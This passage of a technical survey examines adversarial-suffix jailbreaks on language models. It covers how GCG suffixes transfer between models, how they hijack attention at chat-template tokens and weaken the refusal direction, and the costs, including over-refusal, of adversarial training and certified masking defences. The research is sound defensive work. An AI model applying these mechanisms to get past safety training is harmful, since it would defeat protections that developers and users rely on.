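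They also compared the models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. A score of 1 means complete agreement. The fine-tuned copies scored above 0.99. Unrelated models scored anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99, even though their cosines were all near zero. A pair can have a high CKA and a near-zero cosine because rotating a model's vectors leaves its CKA unchanged. Two models can therefore arrange their prompts in nearly the same pattern but rotate it differently, much like the two tables of coordinates above. For such a pair, we would expect attacks on text to transfer and attacks on vectors to fail.

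### Following a suffix through the layers

If the shared weakness isn't in the embeddings, it must come from what the later layers do with them. These layers first apply attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For each position, an attention step gives that position and every earlier one a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. It then transforms the vector at each of these positions, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. Each layer runs several such steps in parallel. Attention is the only part of a transformer that connects different positions, so a suffix can affect the answer only through it.

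Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma 2 2B to find out how a suffix influences the model's answer. In a chat, software places a few fixed template tokens between the user's message and the answer. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every jailbreak failed when the template tokens couldn't attend to the suffix. Stopping the answer tokens from attending to it directly had much less effect.

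The suffix does more than make the model begin with "Sure", the affirmative opening that GCG's loss rewards. When the researchers wrote that opening into the answer themselves and blocked the route again, most of the suffixes still lost more than 60% of their successes.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, which produced a jailbreak in most cases even though the failed prompt kept its own suffix.

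To measure how strongly a suffix affects these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output Y at the last template token into the parts that come from different stretches of the prompt. The dominance of a stretch T, which contributes the vector Y_T, is

(Y_T·Y) / |Y|²

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), so Y = (4, 0). The suffix then has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has 0.25. The values for all parts of the prompt always add up to 1.

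GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same place, including random characters, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In one example, the influence of the harmful request faded from about the seventh layer and the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

Hijacking was also stronger in more universal suffixes. Across 350 suffixes, a suffix's dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests it could break. (A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and 1 means the same order.) The link remained when the researchers looked only at prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of successful jailbreaks. There was no such correlation in the first and last layers.

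This is a plausible reason for universality, because if the suffix supplies most of what reaches the template tokens, the request before it matters less. A correlation of 0.55 leaves a lot unexplained, but Ben-Tov and colleagues also found causal evidence. They took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and scaled them down to a tenth of their size. The success rate on a set of GCG prompts fell from about 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 percentage points.

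### Shifts along the refusal direction

We can also describe a suffix's effect by where it moves the model's internal vectors. The refusal direction is the average vector for harmful prompts minus the average vector for harmless ones, both taken at the last token in a chosen layer. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, while subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

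Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used it to study transfer on a large scale. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, for each of four open models, which gave them 10,000 suffixes per model. They then split the movement that a suffix causes into two parts. The push is the loss of alignment with the refusal direction v,

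push = a·v − a′·v

where a is the internal vector without the suffix and a′ is the vector with it. The orthogonal shift is the distance the vector moves at right angles to v.

For example, let v be (1, 0), and suppose a suffix moves the vector from (3, 1) to (1, 4). The push is 2 and the orthogonal shift is 3. Suppose a second suffix moves the vector from (3, 1) to (5, 4). Its orthogonal shift is also 3, but its push is −2, so it makes the request look more like something to refuse. Both suffixes move the vector the same total distance, √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. So even in a later layer, we can't tell from the distance alone whether a suffix helps the attacker.

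Suffixes that transferred well mainly had a large push. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and how much it mattered depended on the model. Requests that were less aligned with the refusal direction to begin with were also easier to jailbreak.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether suffixes carry over because the new request is similar to the one they were made for. They used 990,000 combinations of suffix and new request per model, and measured similarity with both the model's own vectors and a separate sentence encoder. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and almost none in Vicuna. An analysis that also included how easy each request was and how strong each suffix was explained 61–79%. A strong suffix seems to work well across requests in general, and some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

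These are correlations, and measuring the push is close to measuring success itself, since a model that is about to comply should have a weaker refusal signal. An earlier version of the paper reported an experiment that reworded the requests. Versions more aligned with the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen 2.5 and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. The refusal direction may also mix harmfulness with refusal, because it is found by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and Zhao and colleagues found that models encode the two separately.

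The two accounts fit together. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that a suffix that crowds out the request at the template tokens also removes the information that would have triggered a refusal, which would appear as a push away from the refusal direction.

*The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a small student project by Xu, locates the split between refusal and compliance at a similar depth. Xu attached learned suffixes to 800 harmful requests and compared the internal vectors of Llama-3.2-1B at the start of its answers. Relative to their spread, the vectors for refusals and harmful answers were furthest apart at layer 9, in the middle of the network. However, only 47 answers were harmful. The vectors also came from the answers themselves, so some of the gap may just reflect differences in wording between refusals and compliant answers.

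### Which models share a weakness?

Hijacking and the refusal direction explain how a suffix works inside one model. A suffix transfers only if another model has a similar weakness, which developers can't fully control. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 75 models of 1 billion weights each, from three separate pre-training runs on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which made 150 models. Then they tried 3,212 jailbreaks in ordinary language and calculated how closely the success rates for individual prompts matched between models.

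| What two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Even models trained on different text had mostly the same weak points, which helps explain why transfer is possible. But all of these models had the same design and safety training, so models from rival companies probably have less in common. The differences in their weak points depended much more on the individual training run than on the text. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run.

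Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared only their initial weights, including the starting values of the embedding matrix. The correlation was 0.822, against 0.823 for comparable models that shared neither initial weights nor training-data order. Starting from the same embeddings made no detectable difference. These jailbreaks weren't optimised suffixes, which could be more sensitive to such details.

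Other studies look for the shared weakness in how models arrange their internal vectors. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models by checking whether each prompt's nearest neighbours among 10,000 prompts were the same from model to model. Jailbreaks tended to transfer better between more similar models, and no very similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

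For GCG suffixes the evidence is more mixed. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to measure how similar models' middle layers are. Within a model family, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the success of transferred suffixes. Across families the correlation was −0.34, so suffixes tended to transfer slightly less well between more similar models. Similarity therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless CKA misses the kind of similarity that matters.

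They then used the idea as a defence by training a model so that its internal vectors for harmful prompts no longer followed the same pattern as another model's. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of suffixes from other models fell from 36% to 1.1%. The training also moved harmful prompts towards the refusal direction, so this isn't a clean test of the explanation. When the researchers only pushed the patterns apart, attacks almost stopped working, but the training had to be so strong that the model's ordinary answers turned to gibberish, which would also prevent it from complying with harmful requests. The full defence was much weaker against attacks on embedding vectors, which still succeeded 40–88% of the time on the two largest models.

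### What is left for embedding distance to explain?

None of these studies tested whether embedding distances predict which suffixes are universal or which transfer, but their results limit what distances could explain.

Models with the same distances between tokens aren't always equally vulnerable. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes built on three open models worked well on those models but had a success rate of zero on versions with extra defensive training. The training used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and keeps the original ones unchanged. LoRA normally doesn't change the embedding matrix, so the distances were probably identical before and after. The result shows that changing only later layers can be enough to stop a suffix, but this defence was designed to do that, so we shouldn't expect every light retraining to have the same effect.

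A suffix can transfer between models whose embedding distances differ. For example, if we doubled every embedding in a model and made the next layer halve whatever it received, all the distances would double and the model would respond to every text exactly as before. The matrix Q in Gupta and colleagues' theorem allows for this because it can stretch vectors as well as rotate them. When two models have different tokenizers, as some in the 2023 experiments did, they split the same suffix into different sequences of tokens, possibly of different lengths, so we can't compare their distances token by token.

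Within a single model, the problem is instead that distance hardly varies. In the earlier placeholder example with embeddings of length 1, every suffix of twenty different tokens lies about 4.5 from the original text, whether it works on none of the requests or 60% of them. Real embeddings differ in length, so real distances would vary somewhat, but mainly because some tokens have longer vectors than others. A suffix's distance is also the same for every request it follows, although Ball and colleagues found that whether a suffix works depends heavily on the request.

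## Does training against embedding perturbations protect against token attacks?

Developers can train a model on small changes to embeddings, even though changes that small can't certify it against suffixes. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts the embeddings of a harmful request in whatever direction makes the model most likely to comply, then trains the model to refuse. Models trained this way usually resist GCG much better than before, although the shifted embeddings rarely match any token. These models resist reworded requests less reliably.

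### How the training works

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied CAT to five open-weight chat models. Each harmful training example consists of a request x, a harmful answer y and a refusal r, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The training repeats these steps:

1. Look up the embedding of each token in the request.
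2. Add a shift δᵢ to each embedding, and use the gradient to adjust the shifts ten times so that y becomes more probable. Shrink any shift that grows longer than ε back to length ε.
3. Change the model's weights so that, given the shifted embeddings, r becomes more probable and y less probable.
4. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.

Steps 3 and 4 minimise

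L = log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) − log p(a | q)

where x + δ is the request with shifted embeddings, and a is a good answer to an ordinary question q. The full version averages each term over many examples and gives the terms different weights. Suppose the model, given the shifted request, assigns a probability of 0.2 to the harmful answer and 0.1 to the refusal. The first two terms then add up to log(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, they add up to −4.5.

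The first term can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate the training, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when it became very low, so they nearly switched it off once it fell below a threshold. They also tested a variant, CAPO, which drops the ordinary conversations and instead penalises departures from the model's original behaviour.

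CAT takes little compute because its search can follow the gradient in short steps, whereas GCG has to test hundreds of candidate token swaps on the full model. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570 passes through the model per adversarial example, while CAT needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for R2D2 over a whole training run and 234,000 for CAT, a ratio of about 700. Their headline figure of 299 is the ratio for CAPO. Part of the difference comes from R2D2's larger batches and longer training.

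### A ball with no other token in it

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average length of a model's token embeddings. They used 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For Gemma and Phi-3, their main text gives 0.1 and their appendix 0.3. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) follows the same convention for GPT-2, with values from 0.05 to 0.10.

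In the models that Jia and colleagues measured, a typical token's nearest neighbour is 1.01 to 1.24 lengths away. A shift of 0.05 covers at most 5% of that distance, and even a shift of 0.3 covers well under half. A shifted vector would therefore normally still round to its own token, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Near-duplicates such as " hi" and "hi" may be exceptions.

If all the tokens in a 20-token request move by 0.05 each, the total distance is only 0.22. About 400 tokens would have to move by 0.05 to match a single swap to a nearest neighbour. A suffix also occupies positions after the request, and the training never perturbs those positions.

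The three-token vocabulary shows why it is puzzling that CAT helps at all against token attacks. With ε = 0.4, training could find the small disc around (1.3, 1) and teach the model to refuse there, but no text produces an embedding in that disc, so this wouldn't protect against token attacks. The token "@@" is 5 away from "ok", far beyond the 0.4 limit, so CAT doesn't directly train the model to refuse it. If CAT does protect against "@@", the model must have learned something from small perturbations that also applies to large ones.

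### Results against suffixes and rewritten requests

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They used GCG and two attacks that produce more natural text, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and in PAIR another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. The table shows the attacks' success rates before and after CAT.

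| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |

So training on vectors that match no token did protect against suffixes. The protection depended on the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAPO's loss but without perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a change of one request each. An attacker who could shift the embeddings by any distance still broke every trained model.

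They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models withstood embedding attacks and how well they withstood GCG. This suggests that the two kinds of robustness are related, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

Later papers reported weaker results on Llama-2-7B. Fu and Wang found that a milder version of CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 41% to 23.6%. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained the model with public code and measured a success rate of 32.5% both before and after. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate rose from 10% to 22.5% after retraining. The protection therefore seems to depend a lot on the details of training, although with 40 requests per test, some of the variation is chance.

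### Adding paraphrases

CAT's weakness against PAIR suggests that a ball around the original request doesn't cover other ways of asking for the same thing. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) rewrote the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies for about half of the training batches, then perturbed the embeddings of the rewritten version. They compared this with CAT alone and with training on the rewritten requests without perturbations.

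In the table, "any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which the plain request or at least one of six attacks succeeded. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal excessive refusals.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
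| Rewritten requests only | 55% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 70% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 12.5% | 65% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Rewritten requests only | 80% | 92.5% | 100% | 92.0% |
| MixAT | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

Training on rewritten requests alone gave little or no protection against suffixes, and on the larger model GCG succeeded more often than before. Training with perturbations alone stopped most suffixes, but more than half of the PAIR attacks still worked. This is the best evidence that embedding perturbations specifically help against token-level attacks, and that training on harmful requests in general would not have had the same effect.

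MixAT was no better than CAT against GCG suffixes on Zephyr, and it was worse on Llama-3-8B, where GCG's success rate was 22.5% against MixAT and 7.5% against CAT. When Dékány and colleagues added GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples, GCG's success rate fell to 2.5% on both models. But this increased Zephyr's training time on one GPU from about two hours to 16.

Attack searches are partly random, so these rates can vary considerably between runs. Dékány and colleagues attacked the same CAT version of Zephyr three times, and the "any attack" rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. For MixAT, it stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%. The difference between the methods is larger than this noise, but small differences within the table could easily be due to chance.

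### Harmful requests that nobody wrote down

Even MixAT covers only the requests in its training set and rewordings of them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this is why simple tricks, such as putting a request in the past tense, still work on models. Their method, DAT, creates new training requests with a diffusion language model, which can fill in text before a given passage as well as after it. For each harmful answer, they use this model to generate 1,000 requests that might have produced it. They keep the 16 that work best on the target model and run CAT on them.

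The paper limits how many steps the search takes but not how far the embeddings can move, so we can't compare its ε with the distance between tokens. It tests 100 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B, using GCG, PAIR, repeated plain requests, random small edits to the text, and prompts from the diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
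| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

As in the MixAT experiment, training with perturbations protected against changes to the tokens, and training on varied text protected against attacks that used varied text. Random edits succeeded on 88% of requests when the model was trained without perturbations and on none when it was trained with them.

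The overall comparison favours DAT because the strongest attack in the test uses the same generation method as DAT's training. Against GCG, DAT did slightly worse than CAT. A fairer comparison would use an attack that none of the methods used in training.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tackle a different weakness. CAT averages the loss over all its harmful examples, so a few requests on which the model still complies may have little influence. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

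T × log(average of exp(loss/T))

where a smaller T puts more weight on the examples with the highest losses. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2. With T = 1 the formula gives 2.43, and the harder example has 88% of the influence on training instead of 50%. WARDEN adjusts T during training.

Adding WARDEN to CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 32.5% to 17.5% on Mistral-7B and, with the better of two versions, from 32.5% to 20% on Llama-2-7B. GCG was still the most successful of the four attacks on both models. The paper acknowledges that giving more weight to hard examples doesn't guarantee protection against attacks very different from those in training.

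### The cost in harmless requests

All of these methods can make a model refuse too much. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, all four models answered at least 98% of XSTest requests before CAT and between 42% and 52% after it. MixAT did better than CAT on two of the models and worse on the other two, and its results varied between training runs, from 62.8% to 88.4% on Zephyr. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B answered 66% of the requests at baseline and 46.4% after either CAT or DAT.

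WARDEN shows the trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests most clearly. One version blocked every attack in its test on Llama-3-8B, but the model answered only 65% of 40 simple, harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. The other version answered all 40, but GCG succeeded against it 17.5% of the time.

Some models learn to refuse requests because of their phrasing rather than their content. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the harmful requests in training were mostly commands. The R2D2 version of Zephyr refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also complied with a politely worded harmful request. Their own CAT models were less sensitive to phrasing. Of 40 harmless commands, the R2D2 model answered 42.5%, the CAT version of Phi-3 answered 65%, and the other CAT models answered at least 95%.

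A model that refuses too much in conversation can still score well on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, because researchers often run them without the chat template tokens. When the template was included, the original Zephyr refused none of 5,700 exam questions, while the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

Excessive refusal could explain part of CAT's success, since a model that refuses more readily is harder to jailbreak by any method. But it can't explain all of that success, because the CAT version of Mistral still complied with 77.5% of PAIR's rewritten requests and answered all 40 harmless commands.

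### A theory from a linear model

Fu and Wang try to explain why perturbing embeddings helps against changes to the input text. They study a much simpler task, in which a model must work out a rule from examples in its prompt and apply it to a new question. Each prompt has its own rule c and contains N examples, each pairing a list of numbers xᵢ with an answer yᵢ = c·xᵢ.

The model multiplies each example xᵢ by an embedding matrix W, then applies a single step of linear attention, which omits the normalisation that makes attention weights add up to 1. During training, an adversary shifts each embedded example Wxᵢ by up to ε to make the model's answer as wrong as possible. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M examples before W is applied, each by up to ρ. These altered examples represent the suffix.

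Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under attack is at most

A × (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + B

where σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of the trained W, σ_min is the smallest of them, and A and B depend on how the inputs are distributed. The limit rises if the attacker can change more examples or change them further. It falls as ε grows, which is their explanation of why CAT works.

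With one number per example, a variance of 1 and a very long prompt, we can see what the training does. W is then a single number σ, and the trained model multiplies the correct answer by

σ² / (σ² + ε²)

If σ = 1, this factor is 1 without adversarial training, 0.8 for ε = 0.5 and 0.5 for ε = 1. It reduces the effect of a tampered example by the same proportion, so the model becomes more robust by responding less to all its examples, including those that haven't been tampered with.

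The bound doesn't measure this drawback. The proof drops the term that would reduce B when the model answers correctly, so B is at least as large as the error of a model that always answers zero. Even with a very large ε, the theorem can't show that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt. The equivalent in a chat model would be refusing every request, which developers need to avoid.

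### Singular values as stretching factors

Singular values describe how much a matrix stretches space in different directions. If W multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, its singular values are 10 and 0.1. A step of length 1 along the first coordinate becomes a step of length 10 in embedding space, while the same step along the second shrinks to 0.1.

A ball of radius ε in embedding space then covers larger input changes in some directions than in others. With ε = 0.5, it covers steps of up to 0.05 in the first direction and up to 5 in the second. An attacker who moves the input by 1 in the first direction ends up far outside the region covered in training. If both singular values were 1, the ball would cover steps of up to 0.5 in every direction.

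The fraction in Fu and Wang's bound reflects this. With ε = 0.5, it is about 1.9 for singular values of 1 and 1, and about 160,000 for 10 and 0.1. Doubling both W and ε leaves the fraction unchanged, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the embeddings.

The same stretching happens to tokens. All one-hot vectors are equally far apart, but after W embeds the three-token vocabulary, "@@" is five times as far from "ok" as "okay" is. This W has singular values of about 6.9 and 0.9.

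### Making the stretching more even

Fu and Wang used the theory to modify CAT. Their version, ER-CAT, adds a penalty for unequal singular values:

β × [(σ₁ − σ̄)² + (σ₂ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)²]

where σ̄ is their average and β sets the strength of the penalty. For singular values of 10 and 0.1 the sum in brackets is about 49, and for equal ones it is zero.

They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, using four suffix attacks and two attacks that rewrite the request. The success rates in the table are averages over the six attacks. The win rate, which measures usefulness, is the share of a model's answers to ordinary questions that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length.

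| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
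| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

The penalty had mixed results. ER-CAT made Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 more robust and slightly less useful. It kept Vicuna and Mistral much more useful than CAT did, but it made Vicuna easier to break with each of the six attacks. Llama-3.1 became much less useful and, on average, no more robust.

These results are weak evidence for the role of singular values because Fu and Wang also changed the weight of the loss on harmful requests, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight on refusing could by itself make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna. Changing β from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the way their training algorithm rescales gradients. Testing a version with the lower weight and no penalty would show how much the penalty contributes.

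Equal singular values also can't be necessary for CAT to work. Xhonneux and colleagues trained only small additions to the linear layers, which probably left the embedding matrix unchanged. If so, the distances between tokens stayed the same while GCG's success rate fell sharply.

### From a linear model to a real one

Fu and Wang's theory extends its results from short moves to long ones by assuming a trained model in which the effect of altering the examples is exactly proportional to the size of the alteration. In that model, a change of 1 has exactly 20 times the effect of a change of 0.05 in the same direction.

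Real language models don't work this way, which is why GCG has to recheck its candidates. A model could refuse under every embedding perturbation within a radius of 0.05 and still comply when one token is replaced. The theory also assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution, which one-hot vectors don't, and that the attacker wants the model to output a wrong number instead of a particular kind of answer.

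Its main prediction, that a larger ε gives more robustness, has little clear support in real models. Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that larger values made Gemma more robust and less useful, but they describe the opposite trend for the same experiment in their appendix. Fu and Wang tried values from 0 to 0.1 and found that Vicuna models trained with CAT lost usefulness quickly as ε grew.

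A more plausible explanation for real models is that perturbations and suffixes exploit the same weakness in later layers. Both have to make an agreeable opening more probable than a refusal, and Ball and colleagues found that successful suffixes weaken the model's internal refusal signal. If embedding shifts also weaken that signal, training the later layers to preserve it would help against both, even when the two inputs are far apart at the first layer. This would also fit CAT's poorer results against PAIR, which can make a request look acceptable without weakening the signal in that way. None of these papers measured the refusal signal before and after CAT, so the explanation is untested.

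## What can be guaranteed by counting changed tokens?

The ℓ0 distance between two texts is the number of tokens that differ, regardless of how far each replacement moves the embedding. Replacing "ok" with either "okay" or "@@" gives an ℓ0 distance of 1, although "@@" moves the embedding five times as far. This measure suits attacks such as GCG, which can put any token into a fixed number of positions. It also doesn't depend on the scale of a model's embeddings.

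### Hiding tokens at random

The simplest guarantee comes from another form of randomized smoothing. Before the model reads a text, we replace each token with a mask with probability β, independently of the others. We make many masked copies this way and score each one 1 if the model handles it safely and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the smoothed score, p.

Now suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. In a share β^d of the copies, the masks hide all d positions. The original and the altered text then look identical, so the model treats them the same way. In the other copies, at least one changed token is visible and the model could do anything. At worst, it handled all of those copies safely before the change and none of them afterwards. Therefore

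smoothed score after the change ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the guaranteed score stays above one half for up to five changed tokens.

| Changed tokens | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.48 |

The table holds for any five replacements, however far the new tokens are from the originals in embedding space. But β = 0.9 leaves only about two visible tokens in a request of twenty, and the model would have to reach a score of 0.95 from those.

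*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a scheme that keeps a random sample of exactly k of a text's N meaningful tokens. The chance that the sample leaves out all r changed tokens is C(N − r, k) / C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. If we keep 2 of 20 tokens and the attacker has changed 5, the chance is 55%. Keeping fewer tokens raises the chance but makes the text harder to classify. According to *CluCERT* (2025), masks disrupt grammar and meaning, and the resulting certificates are ineffective against attacks that preserve a text's meaning.

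### The worst case as a packing problem

Chen and colleagues, in their work on worst-case robustness, derive this bound from a method that works for many kinds of noise. They treat finding the bound as a knapsack problem, in which someone packs items of different weights and values into a bag. Each possible noisy copy is an item. Its weight is the probability of getting that copy from the original text, and its value is the probability of getting it from the altered text. The worst model is safe on copies with a total weight of p, chosen so that their total value is as low as possible. We can find these copies by packing the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first.

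With masks, β = 0.9 and one changed token, the copies that show the original token have a total weight of 0.1 and no value, because the altered text can't produce them. The worst model packs these first, then reaches p = 0.95 by adding 0.85 from the copies that hide the token. Those copies have equal weight and value, so the guaranteed score is 0.85, as in the table. With normally distributed noise added to an input vector, the same procedure gives Cohen and colleagues' formula. The embedding bound applies that formula to a model's weights instead.

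The method also covers noise that replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks. For the same p and a moderate β, random tokens give a guarantee at least as strong as masks do, but any advantage almost disappears with a large vocabulary. In both cases, nobody can prove a stronger guarantee from p alone.

### Two tokens for a safety detector

Chen and colleagues apply the method to safety detectors, which label a request as safe or unsafe before a chat model answers it. The detectors are ordinary language models prompted to do this labelling. Another model tries to repair each noisy copy before the detector labels it, and p is the share of copies that the detector flags as unsafe.

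Short requests make it hard to keep p above one half. The researchers estimated by hand that someone would have to remove about three tokens, on average, to erase the harmful meaning of an AdvBench request. If a request has three such tokens, the masks hide all of them in a share β³ of the copies. Unless the detector also flags harmless text, p can't exceed 1 − β³, which is 0.27 for β = 0.9. A smaller β allows a higher p but weakens the guarantee. After one replacement, the guaranteed score is at most β − β³, which never exceeds 0.385, so no choice of β can guarantee that a majority of the copies are still flagged as harmful.

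Chen and colleagues get around this by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.000046. The system then treats a request as harmful if the detector flags more than about one noisy copy in 22,000. They chose this value by testing the detector on harmless prompts, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. If it flags none of a prompt's copies, then with 99% confidence its true false-alarm rate on that prompt is below 0.000046. They didn't check the threshold on a separate set of harmless prompts.

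The table gives the average number of replacements, anywhere in the request, that the certificates cover at β = 0.1.

| Detector | Random masks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The average of 2.02 for GPT-4o is close to the limit set by the requests' meaning, which the researchers estimate at 2.12 on average. If changing three tokens can make a request harmless, a detector shouldn't flag every version with three changes. When the researchers used GPT-4o to repair the masked copies for the Llama-3-8B detector, the radius rose to 2.76. They suggest that GPT-4o reconstructs harmful-looking requests from context even after the harmful words are gone.

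These radii depend on the threshold being tiny. Averaged over six combinations of detector and noise, the radius was below one token at a threshold of 0.01 and zero at 0.1. Even at the tiny threshold, increasing β to 0.9 reduced the radius for Llama-3-8B with masks to 0.12.

For suffixes, Chen and colleagues add twenty copies of a padding string to the end of the request and apply noise to everything after the first ten tokens. The padding has the same purpose as the placeholders we used to bring suffixes under the embedding bound. With β = 0.25, the Llama-3-8B detector has an average radius of 6.41 tokens with random tokens and 6.57 with masks. Masks could give a radius of at most seven at this β and threshold, because 0.25⁷ is just above 0.000046 and 0.25⁸ is below it.

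The radius counts replacements inside the padded region, so it doesn't cover a typical GCG suffix of twenty tokens. A larger β increases the radius, which reaches 12.35 tokens with masks at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the radius is infinite, but only because the detector then ignores everything after the first ten tokens. The detector would also ignore an ending that makes the request harmless, such as an instruction not to answer.

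### Why attack tests give higher figures

Chen and colleagues also attacked several defences directly, with full access to each one, adding up to twenty tokens. The table shows how many of 50 AdvBench requests the models still refused, judged by stock refusal phrases.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four deterministic defences | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Random characters | 62% | 68% | 64% |
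| Random tokens | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masks | 86% | 88% | 80% |

The deterministic defences were a filter for improbable text, a reminder to be safe, an optimised safety prompt and the examples of refusals that Zeming Wei and colleagues proposed. They had often worked well against attackers who didn't know about them.

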